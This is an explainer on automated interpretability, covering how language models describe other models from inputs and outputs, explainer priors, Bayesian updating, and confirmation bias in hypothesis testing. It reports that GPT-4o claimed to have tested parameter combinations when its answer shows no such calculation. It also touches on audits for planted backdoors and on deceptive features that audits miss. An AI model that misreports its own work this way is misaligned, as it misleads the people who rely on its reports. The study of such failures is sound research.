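# Explainer priors and confabulation in automatically written descriptions of AI models

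## How one model describes another from its inputs and outputs

Neural networks learn most of what they do from data, and nobody specifies in advance what a given network, or a given part of one, will respond to. One way to find out is to give it inputs and examine the outputs. Since 2023, researchers have handed much of this work to language models. The language model reads a record of inputs and outputs, or runs its own trials, and then writes a plain-language description, such as "this unit responds to road transport" or "this chatbot misreads code when the variable names are misleading." This practice is usually called automated interpretability.

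In this section, the target is the system under study, the explainer is the language model that studies it, and the description is the explainer's final statement. In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) accept as a target any function that turns a text into a number, including a single neuron in a language model or a statistical model of how one region of the brain responds to language. A target can also be as large as a whole chat model. In either case, the explainer sees only the target's inputs and outputs.

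The difficulty is that the explainer could write a sensible description of many targets without any data, because its training text covered transport, code, neurons and chatbots at great length. When it does have data, the description doesn't show which words came from the data.

### From inputs to a scored description

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 small description problems with known answers. In one problem, for example, the target takes a word or phrase and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the input relates to a hidden concept, road transport.

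The inputs may come from a person, a fixed dataset or the explainer itself, and the target returns an output for each one. In the FIND benchmark's tests of concepts, the target uses another language model, Vicuna-13B, which is instructed to reply 1 if an input is related to the concept and 0 if it is not. The output is the probability of a 1 divided by the combined probability of a 1 or a 0. Across FIND's 140 basic concepts, inputs that people had listed as related scored 0.85 on average, while unrelated inputs scored 0.08. These averages are far apart, but a single unexpected score is weak evidence.

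Next the explainer forms hypotheses. If "truck" and "bus" score high, the results fit road transport, transport in general, engines and heavy vehicles equally well. In the run that Schwettmann and colleagues published, GPT-4 then tried several forms of transport to determine whether the function responded to land, sea or air travel. Some newer systems require the explainer to list its hypotheses. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, describe an agent that writes three to five hypotheses in every round before it proposes the next experiments. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) maintains competing hypotheses and, if the evidence supports several about equally, reports them all.

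In a separate step, the explainer condenses a dozen or a hundred observations into a phrase that also applies to every input it never tried. "Transport" and "road transport" may fit the same dozen observations, but only "transport" includes ferries. Finally, the description is scored, usually by how well a person or another language model can use it to predict the target's behavior.

### Reading a fixed set of examples

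In the one-shot form, the explainer reads examples that somebody else has selected and writes its description in a single pass. OpenAI made this form well known in May 2023 with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. A survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), puts the number of neurons at 307,200. According to the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the method runs the model over 50,000 texts, keeps the 20 on which a neuron fires most strongly, and shows those to GPT-4 with the neuron's activation at each word or word fragment. Strongly activating examples produced better descriptions than random ones, but using them means that the explainer sees few texts on which the neuron stays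 quiet.

In the same month Singh and colleagues published SASC, short for Summarize and Score. SASC runs the three-word sequences in a body of text through the target, takes a random 30 of the 50 sequences with the highest outputs, and has GPT-3 summarise them. This yields five candidate descriptions, and SASC keeps the one that scores best. On 54 artificial targets with known concepts, it recovered the right concept 88% of the time when the text was on the target's own subject, and 67% when the text came from a dataset picked at random. The explainer was the same in both conditions, so the drop came from the change of text. Singh and colleagues note that a mathematical description is hard to reach if the text contains no mathematics. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that even the lower figure overstates the method's accuracy, since all the text came from the collection that defined the targets.

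### Letting the explainer choose its queries

In the interactive form, the explainer picks an input, sees the result, picks another, and stops when it has a description. FIND introduced agents of this kind for black-box functions. GPT-4, the best of the 2023 agents, had a command to run the target function on any input and a prompt asking it to explain the function. It worked without human help but still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. In 2024, an overlapping team at MIT applied the approach to vision models with MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent. Atkinson and Feucht list its tools, which include fetching the images that excite a neuron most, generating a new image from a caption, editing an existing image, and logging the result for the next round. With tools like these, an explainer can change one thing in an image that excites the neuron and check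 whether the neuron still responds, while a one-shot explainer has to work from examples that may differ in many ways at once.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an agent, HYVE, that writes a plan before each test, stating which result would refute the current hypothesis. A refuted hypothesis goes back into the record for the next attempt.

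An explainer that works as an agent takes more work to run than one that answers in one shot. *AnyBottle* (2026) judges MAIA impractical for a dictionary of thousands of units but practical once only a handful remain. The extra work does not always produce a better answer. Haklay and colleagues tested an agent and a one-shot explainer, both using Claude Opus 4.1, on parts of language models that human researchers had already described in published studies. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls for each part, while the one-shot version read a fixed package of results. Across six tasks, the two agreed with the human accounts to a similar degree. The tools in that study looked inside the target model, so the result applies only by analogy to explainers that work purely from inputs and outputs. The similar scores may also be partly due to the scoring method, which counts only the final answer and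 ignores how the explainer reached it.

### Current use

By 2025, researchers were using such agents to study working models. SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), looks for the visual features a vision model relies on. For instance, it changes the colour of a suit and checks whether the model's score changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains an explainer to describe how a reward model, which grades a chatbot's answers during training, arrives at its grades, then uses the descriptions to find and reduce biases. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include automated auditing by language models among the promising ways to look for planted backdoors and misaligned values, and note that an agent can work from behaviour alone.

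*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest example of behaviour-only work on whole chat models. Its system, CHIVE, starts from ordinary user conversations and samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts. An investigator model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags something unexpected. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs after each edit. An independent judge rates how well these experiments support the explanation. A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars.

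In one case, the target was Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, which was asked to explain a short animation script. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma claimed that calling the function randomNum with the values 10 and 2 returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. This experiment supports the resulting description, which attributes the mistake to the parameter names. Karvonen and colleagues still don't treat such explanations as ground truth. They call them "often compelling" but expect many to be partly incorrect or to miss important causes, so they grade predictions only against the measured outcomes of the edits.

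### What the explainer expects, and what a reader believes

The explainer prior is the probability the explainer assigns to each possible description before it sees any data from the target. Suppose a function returns Tokyo for Japan. The example fits both "capital city" and "largest city", but the explainer is much more likely to guess "capital city", and that guess will usually be right. Without some prior, no explainer could generalize from a dozen examples.

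Confabulation is a misuse of the prior in which an explainer states a description as a finding when the description came from its own expectations and the evidence does not support it. A model explaining its own answers is a separate problem because it may draw on what Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, call privileged access to its own internals. An outside explainer has only the target's outputs and its own expectations.

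*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the standard distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, which readers easily confuse. A description is plausible if a reader finds it credible, and faithful if it matches what the target does. (The paper's own definition of faithfulness is stricter and requires a match with the model's true reasoning process. Inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether a description meets that standard, and Karvonen and colleagues likewise restrict their explanations to claims about behaviour that an experiment can check.) CHIVE's records show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. They contain many prompt edits that the agent considered promising enough to test but that shifted the behaviour by 15 percentage points or less.

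### Four outcomes

An explainer can get a description right by learning from the target's inputs and outputs. One of FIND's functions returns a country's capital, except for South American countries, for which it returns "undefined". An explainer that queries Peru, gets "undefined", tries Argentina and reports the exception has learned it from the target's outputs, because general knowledge about capitals would not have suggested it.

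An explainer can also guess correctly. An earlier study explained how a language model tracks which object is in which box. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude could guess a high-level account close to the published one without any experimental evidence. If an explainer presented such a guess as the result of its investigation, that would be a confabulation, but checking the answer against the target would not expose it because the answer would be true.

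Descriptions can also be too broad or too narrow. For a target that picked out ungrammatical text, SASC returned "language", which fits every input and so can't be used to predict which ones the target picks out. Leo Gao, who co-wrote the OpenAI work, noticed early on that GPT-4's descriptions of neurons were too broad. "Buses" would be too narrow for a function that responds to all road transport. Both errors are hard to spot because the description holds for the examples a reader is likely to think of first.

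A description can also be wrong. SAIA at first concluded that a teddy-bear detector relied on educational settings, a plausible guess because teddy bears often appear there. When SAIA reviewed its results, it found that the highest scores went with direct interaction with a child. Such errors don't always come from the explainer's expectations. SASC's success rate fell from 88% to 68% when Singh and colleagues added heavy random noise to the outputs of their artificial targets, even though the explainer and the text stayed the same.

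### Why a wrong description matters in an audit

Auditors use descriptions to decide where to look next, and seldom have the true answer to compare them with. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that picks out the 1,000 internal features of a model that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds no cause of deception among them and declares the model safer. But a feature that contributes to deception can have a harmless-sounding description, so the team may never have examined it. A description can also attribute to a reward model a bias that it lacks, and a developer may then waste effort or damage the model by retraining it to remove that bias.

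*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the model's reasons. The judge would question an obviously bad explanation. A plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, because the judge mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning when making a decision with legal consequences.

This problem gets worse at scale, because a single explainer that labels every neuron in a model applies the same priors to each and can repeat the same mistake across all of them. Human investigators are somewhat independent of one another, as Barez and colleagues point out, and one may catch what another missed.

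## How expectation and evidence combine into a hypothesis

Any finite record of inputs and outputs fits many descriptions, so an explainer needs its prior to choose among them. Further queries narrow the choice but never settle it, because some remaining descriptions agree on every input tried so far but differ on untried inputs.

### A worked example of Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, fixes how much weight the prior and the data should each have. If h is a candidate description and D is the record of inputs and outputs, then

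p(h|D) ∝ p(D|h) × p(h)

The explainer's prior for a description h is p(h). The likelihood, p(D|h), is the probability of getting the outputs D if h is true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for every candidate description, then rescaling the products so that they add up to 1, gives p(h|D), the probability of each description given those outputs.

Suppose the target responds to road transport, and the explainer gives the description "transport" a prior of 0.9 and "road transport" a prior of 0.1. It queries "bus", "lorry" and "bicycle", and all three score high. Both descriptions predict these high scores, so their likelihoods are equal. The odds stay at 9 to 1 in favour of the wrong description, and querying thirty more road vehicles would not change them.

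Then the explainer tries "ferry" and gets a low score. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong. A low score for "ferry" then has probability 0.05 if the true description is "transport" and 0.95 if it is "road transport". Multiplying by the priors gives 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the probability of "road transport" rises to 0.095/0.140, or about 0.68. A low score for "aeroplane" raises it to about 0.98. Each low score multiplies the odds of "road transport" by 19, so two are enough to overturn a strong prior. An explainer that started at 0.99 for "transport" would reach only about 0.78 for "road transport" after the same two scores.

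This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which may not hold in practice. FIND's road-transport function gets its scores from another language model, and if that model tends to underrate boats and aircraft, the two low scores have a common cause and are weaker evidence than the calculation assumes. The calculation also covers only the descriptions that the explainer has thought of. "Land transport", which includes trains, fits all five answers as well as "road transport" does, and an explainer that never considers it will reach 98% confidence without having queried a train.

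How the inputs were selected also matters. The three high scores carried no information because the explainer had picked the words itself. Suppose instead that someone had drawn three words at random from everything the target scores highly, and that half of all transport words name road vehicles. A target that responds to transport in general would yield three road vehicles only one time in eight, while a road-transport target would do so every time. The odds in favor of general transport would drop from 9:1 to 9:8. A one-shot explainer that reads strongly activating texts receives roughly this kind of sample, so the absence of ferries is already evidence for road transport.

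### Where the prior comes from

An explainer's prior is a by-product of training on text, and the simplest influence on it is how often things appear in that text. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave small open language models 50 variants of prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and measured the probability the models assigned to each outcome. Every model was biased towards heads, some heavily. Some of the models have a single token for "heads" but need two for "tails", which Gupta and colleagues attribute to "tails" being rare in the training data. Real coins land on heads about half the time, so the bias must come from how people write about them.

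Ease of naming probably matters too. The explainer has to describe the target in a short phrase, and "transport" is one word. Describing a target that responds to both road vehicles and umbrellas would take a clause, and a pattern that English has no name for may never become a candidate. The form of the request also limits the candidates, since an explainer asked which concept a target responds to is unlikely to propose a rule about word length.

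The wording of the prompt can also shift the prior directly, but the effect is limited. When Gupta and colleagues stated the coin's bias in the prompt ("When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time"), models without instruction tuning (extra training that makes a model follow requests) still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%, whatever X was. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mostly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%.

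These influences all favour concepts that are salient to people, because people wrote the training text, coined the names and phrased the prompt. Such concepts are often a good guess when the target has also learned from human text, but they are a worse guess for a single neuron, which may respond to a mixture that no one has had reason to name.

People make similar errors. In 1967 the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman studied a test in which clinicians judge patients from their drawings of a person. Clinicians commonly reported that suspicious patients drew unusual eyes, although research had given the idea little support. The Chapmans showed students drawings, each labelled with the supposed patient's symptoms, and arranged the pairs so that no symptom went with any particular feature. The students still reported the same associations as the clinicians. The Chapmans called this an illusory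 correlation, and it persisted even when they built the opposite relation into the drawings. The students had seen all the evidence, but they reported the ordinary association between eyes and suspicion as a finding. The parallel with language models is imperfect, since the students answered from memory and an explainer usually has the whole record in its prompt.

### Measuring a prior

An ordinary description mixes the prior with the evidence. To isolate the prior, one can give a model questions in which the evidence favours no answer. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical procedure.

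The procedure needs a fixed list of possible answers. For each prompt, it takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each answer and subtracts the logarithm for one reference answer. It then assumes that the result for prompt i, written y, has three parts:

yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise

The term u is the prior, which is the same for every prompt, and δᵢ is the evidence in prompt i. This is Bayes' rule again, written as a sum because it uses logarithms. An optimiser finds the u that best fits all the prompts, with a mild pull towards equal probabilities. A further step estimates the uncertainty in u. When the prompts contain no evidence, δᵢ drops out and the estimate is close to a plain average of the measured values.

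After checking that the procedure could recover a prior they had planted in artificial data, Cheng and colleagues tested it on a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They gave three small open models strings of random letters and offered the 26 possible shifts as answers. Random letters have no hidden message, so they give no reason to prefer any shift, yet each model gave some shifts clearly higher probability than others. Gemma 3 4B put much of its probability on a single small shift, which Cheng and colleagues tentatively connect with the shift of 3 in the traditional Caesar cipher. Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts. The test can't fully separate a prior about ciphers from a general tendency to produce certain numerals, because a model that writes "3" more often than "17" in any context would give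 much the same result.

They also applied the method to questions about social groups that can't be answered from the context, so the correct answer is "unknown". Gemma 3 4B had similar scores for disability and religion on a standard bias measure, but the inferred priors differed a good deal. On religion, the model put most of its probability on "unknown", and the rest leaned towards the stereotype. On disability, it put little on "unknown" and divided the rest between answers for and against the stereotype, which means it was guessing.

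An explainer's prior over descriptions is harder to measure in this way. Descriptions are open-ended, so somebody would first have to list candidates, and any description missing from the list would get no probability, however much the explainer favoured it. The method also needs the probabilities behind a model's output, and Gupta and colleagues note that the makers of closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude don't release these in full. Cheng and colleagues have kept the evidence term constant in every experiment so far, so the method has not yet separated prior from evidence in a case where both are present.

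### How far examples correct a biased start

Coin flips allow an exact comparison with Bayes' rule, because the right answer after any sequence of flips is easy to calculate. After measuring their models' lean towards heads, Gupta and colleagues put sequences of flips from a biased coin into the prompt and compared each model's probability of heads with the coin's true bias. Three flips greatly improved Llama-3.1-8B's estimate, and a hundred improved it further, though it still did not match the true bias. Model size made no clear difference within the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion parameters), and the largest model was often slightly worse.

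They then followed the models flip by flip through sequences of 100 flips, in which the coin's chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through. A standard Bayesian learner counts heads and tails and weighs all flips equally. The models' behaviour better fitted a version that gives older flips less weight, by multiplying both counts by a factor γ below 1 before adding each new flip. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. With a γ of 0.88, the total count never exceeds about eight flips' worth of evidence, and with 0.47, about two.

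Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of the error comes from bad priors. The claim about updating needs some qualification. Forgetting old flips makes sense when a coin's bias changes halfway through, but a learner that keeps only two flips' worth of evidence will never settle on the bias of a steady coin. If explainers treat a target's outputs the same way, a longer record will stop helping them quite early. The experiment can't establish that they do, because it used small open models and the answer was a single number, whereas an explainer has to propose candidate rules as well as weigh them.

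### GPT-4o against a Bayesian learner

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, put a language model to that harder task and gave Bayesian learners the same data. Their targets came in three kinds. The first was a set of 100 short programs that process lists of numbers, for instance by returning the third one. The second was a set of 46 formal languages, which are rules for generating strings of letters, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The third was an equation from economics for the satisfaction, or utility, that a consumer gets from a basket of goods:

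U = (Σ aᵢxᵢʳ)^(1/r)

where xᵢ is the quantity of each good. An observation of the equation shows two baskets and reveals only which one has the higher utility. From such comparisons the explainer has to recover the weights aᵢ and the exponent r.

GPT-4o, the explainer, read 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 randomly selected observations and stated the rule it inferred. For programs and languages, another version of GPT-4o then graded the stated rule against the true one on a scale from 0 to 10. The score for the equation depended on how far the estimated numbers were from the true ones. The Bayesian learners came from earlier studies, one for each kind of target. Each searched an explicit space of hypotheses that contained the true rule, and those for programs and languages started with a preference for simpler hypotheses. An explainer of an unknown target has no guarantee that the true rule is among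 the hypotheses it considers, so the learners' scores are best read as a measure of how much it is possible to learn from the data.

With very few observations, GPT-4o did better than the Bayesian learners on programs and formal languages. Geng and colleagues suggest that it was drawing on prior knowledge, and a good prior should help most when evidence is scarce. GPT-4o's scores peaked at about 10 observations and stayed roughly level up to 100, while the Bayesian learners kept improving on all three kinds of target. The later observations therefore contained useful information that GPT-4o didn't use.

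Two human experts examined 60 failures, 20 each on programs, equations and formal languages, all with scores below 2 out of 10. In 17 of the program failures they found overcomplication, in which the model reads too much into the data and states a needlessly complex rule. In 16 of the equation failures they found overlooking, in which the model draws a vague or careless conclusion without working through the observations. Of the formal language failures, 8 showed overcomplication, 11 showed overlooking and 1 showed neither. Because the experts examined only the worst attempts, these figures don't give the rate of either error across all the targets.

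One of the program failures shows how an explainer can keep an expectation despite contrary data. The target program returned the third number in a list, but GPT-4o described it as sorting the list and returning the third smallest number, a routine familiar from programming exercises. Some of the observations fit both rules. For the list 36, 17, 96, the answer is 96 either way. But the prompt also contained data that ruled out sorting. In the first observation in the published record, the list is 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51 and the output is 5, whereas the third smallest number is 51.

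The equation failures include a clearer case of confabulation. For a basket of four goods, GPT-4o gave weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 and an exponent of 0.5, said it had reached them after "testing various combinations", and called the result a good fit. The true weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, with an exponent of 0.4. GPT-4o's answer lists steps for fitting such a function but contains no calculation. Its function gives the second basket in the first published pair the higher utility, although the target preferred the first. The difficulty of the task may partly explain the wrong numbers, since few people could fit several unknown numbers to a hundred comparisons without a computer, but it doesn't justify the claim to have tested them.

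### Reading somebody else's queries

In another condition, GPT-4o started with 10 random observations and then made its own queries for up to 50 rounds. Its scores rose on all three kinds of target, either because the queries produced better data or because the process of making them helped the model infer the target. Geng and colleagues separated these possibilities with a yoked condition, a design from research on human learning in which one learner passively receives the data that another has collected. GPT-4o received the results of the earlier queries as ordinary observations, without the reasoning behind them. It did worse on every kind of target than the version that had made the queries itself.

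A Bayesian learner would reach the same conclusion in both conditions, because who thought of a query has no bearing on p(D|h) if each query depends only on earlier results. GPT-4o's description therefore depended on something besides its prior and the data. Llama-3.3-70B showed the same effect. It did consistently worse with GPT-4o's query results than with its own queries, and about as well as it did with random observations, or slightly better. GPT-4o's queries weren't especially informative to the Bayesian learners either, so better data can't account for the whole gain.

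The yoked condition removed both the choice of queries and the written analysis that went with it. Other results in the same study suggest that the analysis itself helped. Compared with querying without such reasoning, analysing its data freely before querying raised GPT-4o's score from 43.4 to 50.8 on programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on formal languages, but only from 34.8 to 38.0 on the equation. An explainer that has to state a hypothesis and then sees a result that contradicts it gets a correction that is easy to miss in a list of a hundred observations. But on a fourth kind of target, a board game with hidden winning conditions, GPT-4o did no better with its own queries than without them.

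### Later models on black boxes

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and more recent models reason at length before they answer. Geng and colleagues ran their tests on one early reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B. Unlike GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 showed some ability to keep learning from additional passive observations, but overall it did not significantly outperform the models without long reasoning.

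Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, tested 19 models on 96 other black boxes, including circuits, ciphers, mechanical systems and game strategies. The best model, OpenAI's o3, exceeded 70% accuracy on most of the easy ones and reached about 40% on most of the hard ones. Yin and colleagues attribute the failures to poorly planned queries. They scored how well each model predicted a black box's behaviour in new cases but didn't compare the models with a Bayesian learner, so their results can't show whether the plateau at 10 observations has moved. For 2026 models, the more relevant evidence comes from experiments in which the data contradict the model's prior knowledge.

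### When the data contradict general knowledge

The first experiments of this kind used flipped labels. The prompt contains a few film reviews, with positive ones labelled "negative" and negative ones labelled "positive", and the model has to label a new review. It will give the flipped label if it follows the examples, and the usual one if it follows the ordinary meaning of the words. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that small models hardly changed their answers. When every example was flipped, the accuracy of GPT-3 models, measured against the usual labels, fell to chance. Only larger models fell well below chance, because they adopted the flipped meaning. These results suggested that evidence has more influence relative to the prior in larger models.

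*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that instruction-tuned models could not follow flipped labels on any of its datasets, although models without that training could do so to some extent. This is relevant because explainers are nearly always instruction-tuned. Further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols for labels restored part of the ability. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models do learn flipped labels at a rate well above chance, but their predictions remained less certain than with ordinary labels, even when examples filled the whole prompt. Arbitrary labels were easier to learn than flipped ones and harder than ordinary ones, as one would expect if a prior were influencing the predictions.

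*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) concludes that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot override the meaning of a label, which at first appears to conflict with earlier results. Its main figure, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, does not support this conclusion, because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can do that. The paper's other figures show that flipped examples cancelled one model's prior without replacing it. After eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with the flipped labels on 52 to 53% of film reviews and with the true labels on the rest. After eight ordinary examples, its accuracy was above 90%.

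*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including some with just over a billion parameters, learned flipped tasks from examples. The two findings are compatible because the paper measures improvement as examples accumulate, and a model can improve steadily but still end up far from full agreement with the new rule.

Flipped labels test only whether a model follows a strange pattern, but an explainer also has to work out the pattern and state it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *SciGame*. They used 20 classical scientific laws and 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026, after the tested models' training data ended. For each, they built one simulated system that obeys the real law and another that obeys an altered version, for example with a changed exponent or an extra interaction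 between the inputs. The model received four observations and had to write down the formula.

| Source of the law | Exact formula found, real law | Exact formula found, altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Classical science | 58.6% | 0% |
| Papers from 2026 | 21.3% | 8.9% |

These are averages over nine models, including GPT-6 Astra. Zhao and colleagues take the collapse in the first row as a sign that familiar laws keep models from accepting altered ones. But an altered law may also be harder to find, since the alteration can make the formula more complicated and four observations leave many formulas open. Difficulty alone probably accounts for a good part of the drop, because success in the second row also fell by more than half when the laws were altered, even though the models could not have memorised those laws from 2026. Difficulty doesn't easily explain why the altered versions of the famous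 laws had the lowest success rate, unless those alterations were harsher. That could be the case, since Zhao and colleagues used separate procedures for the two collections. When models could choose their own experiments, the best result on the altered classical laws was 1.7%.

Models in SciGame are told that there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) withheld that information in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They placed 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes, where one physical law differed from normal, and told them only to explore. In one scene, two balls rise when they come close together. A separate language model judged whether each final report identified the altered law and whether the recorded experiments supported its claims. GPT-6 Astra passed both checks in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did.

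Experiments supported GPT-6 Astra's claims in 97.6% of runs, but it identified the law in only 19.0%, usually because it stopped at a partial finding. Claude Opus 5 named the correct law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. By the judge's standard, its experiments had not established the laws it named correctly. Comparing the reports only with the true laws would have given the two models similar scores.

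Some models ignored contradictions. After observing a ball start to move with nothing touching it, Gemini 3.7 Flash continued with the tests it had already planned. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6% when Yang and colleagues told it that laws might be altered and gave it a clue about the scene. Because they added the warning and the clue together, it is unclear which of them helped.

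Yang and colleagues also included a room with ordinary physics, where the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports because they either claimed an altered law that didn't exist or explained normal behaviour without adequate support. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, noticed that a ball travelled farther on a grey tile and concluded that the tile had less friction. The tile was only decoration, and the ball had already been moving before each push.

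## How expectation steers the choice of queries

An explainer that chooses its own queries may not test the cases that would show its first guess is wrong. Suppose the target responds to every kind of transport, but the explainer suspects "road transport". It tries "lorry", "taxi" and "motorbike", and all three score high. The scores fit "transport" equally well, but an explainer that considers only "road transport" sees three successful predictions and may stop there.

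A positive test is a query that the current hypothesis predicts will fit the target's rule, and a negative test is one that it predicts will not. All three words above were positive tests. "Ferry" would have been a negative test, and its high score would have shown that the hypothesis was too narrow.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Participants proposed further sets of three numbers, wrote down their reason for each, and learned whether the set fitted. They could announce a rule at any point and continue if it was wrong, for up to 45 minutes in total. Only 6 of the 29 were right on their first announcement, although 21 eventually found the rule.

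The starting example suggests a more specific rule, such as even numbers that go up by two. Anyone who believes this and tries only sets that fit it, such as 8, 10, 12, will hear "yes" every time. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, because it fits the actual rule but not the hypothesis.

Wason compared how often people made negative and positive tests, and *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives his figures as ratios of negative to positive. The mean ratio was 1.79 for people who were right at their first announcement and 0.24 for the rest. Among those who were wrong at first, the ratio was 0.50 for people who succeeded at the second announcement and 0.19 for people who didn't. These groups are small, and the people who made more negative tests may also have been better at the task in other ways. Psychologists nonetheless came to treat the 2-4-6 task as a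 standard demonstration of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief instead of evidence against it.

### When a positive test can refute a hypothesis

In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed that positive testing is not always a mistake. Its value depends on how the set of inputs that fit the hypothesis relates to the set that fit the true rule. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out the possible relations, which the table below describes. A test refutes a hypothesis when the result differs from what the hypothesis predicted.

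| Hypothesis compared with the true rule | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | No | No |
| Too narrow: the rule covers everything in the hypothesis and more | No | Yes, if the input fits the rule |
| Too broad: the hypothesis covers everything in the rule and more | Yes, if the input does not fit the rule | No |
| Partial overlap | Yes, if the input does not fit the rule | Yes, if the input fits the rule |
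| No overlap | Yes, every time | Yes, if the input fits the rule |

If the hypothesis is "road transport" but the target responds to all transport, positive tests can't show that the hypothesis is too narrow, because every road vehicle scores high. Negative tests use examples that don't fit the hypothesis, such as "ferry" and "banana". "Ferry" refutes the hypothesis by scoring high, but "banana" scores low, as both descriptions predict, so it doesn't reveal the error.

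If the hypothesis is "transport" and the target responds only to road transport, the hypothesis is too broad. "Ferry" is then a positive test, and a low score on it refutes the hypothesis. Negative tests can't refute it, because nothing outside transport can score high. "Ferry" would also expose the opposite error, where the hypothesis is "road transport" and the target responds to all transport, because the two descriptions disagree about it.

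Queries that refute a wrong hypothesis are much harder to find when the hypothesis is too narrow than when it is too broad. Suppose one word in a hundred names a means of transport, and half of those words name road vehicles. If the correct description is "road transport" but the explainer believes "transport", each transport word it picks at random has a one in two chance of refuting its hypothesis. If the correct description is "transport" but the explainer believes "road transport", each word it picks at random from outside its category has about a 1 in 200 chance. It can improve those odds by testing near misses such as ferries and trains, but it will only do so if it can imagine a broader category that includes them. An explainer's prior therefore affects its negative tests as well as its positive ones.

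### Language models and hidden number rules

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's task for language models. Each episode started with three whole numbers that fitted a hidden rule. The model guessed the rule, proposed another three numbers, learned whether they fitted, and guessed again, for up to 45 rounds. It wasn't told whether its guesses were right. The rules came in groups of four, and every starting set in a group fitted all four rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". The test used four groups with five starting sets each. Each starting set appeared once with each of its group's four rules as the hidden rule, which made 80 episodes.

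Another language model converted the latest guess into a short program, which checked the proposed numbers to classify the test as positive or negative. A separate model judged whether each guess matched the hidden rule. An episode counted as a success if any guess was right, even if the model later abandoned it.

The study covers eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice, with and without thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. With the plain instructions, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven made more positive than negative tests, with ratios of negative to positive tests between 0.14 (about one negative test in eight) and 0.72. Across models and instructions, higher ratios were associated with higher success.

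Thinking mode doesn't fit that pattern. It raised success in all three Qwen3 models while lowering the ratio:

| Model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Ratio without thinking | Ratio with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Better first guesses can't explain the improvement in the two larger models. Qwen3-32B's first guess was right in 23% of episodes without thinking and only 15% with it. Thinking must have helped the model after the first guess, either by leading it to choose more revealing tests of the same kind or by helping it draw better conclusions from the results.

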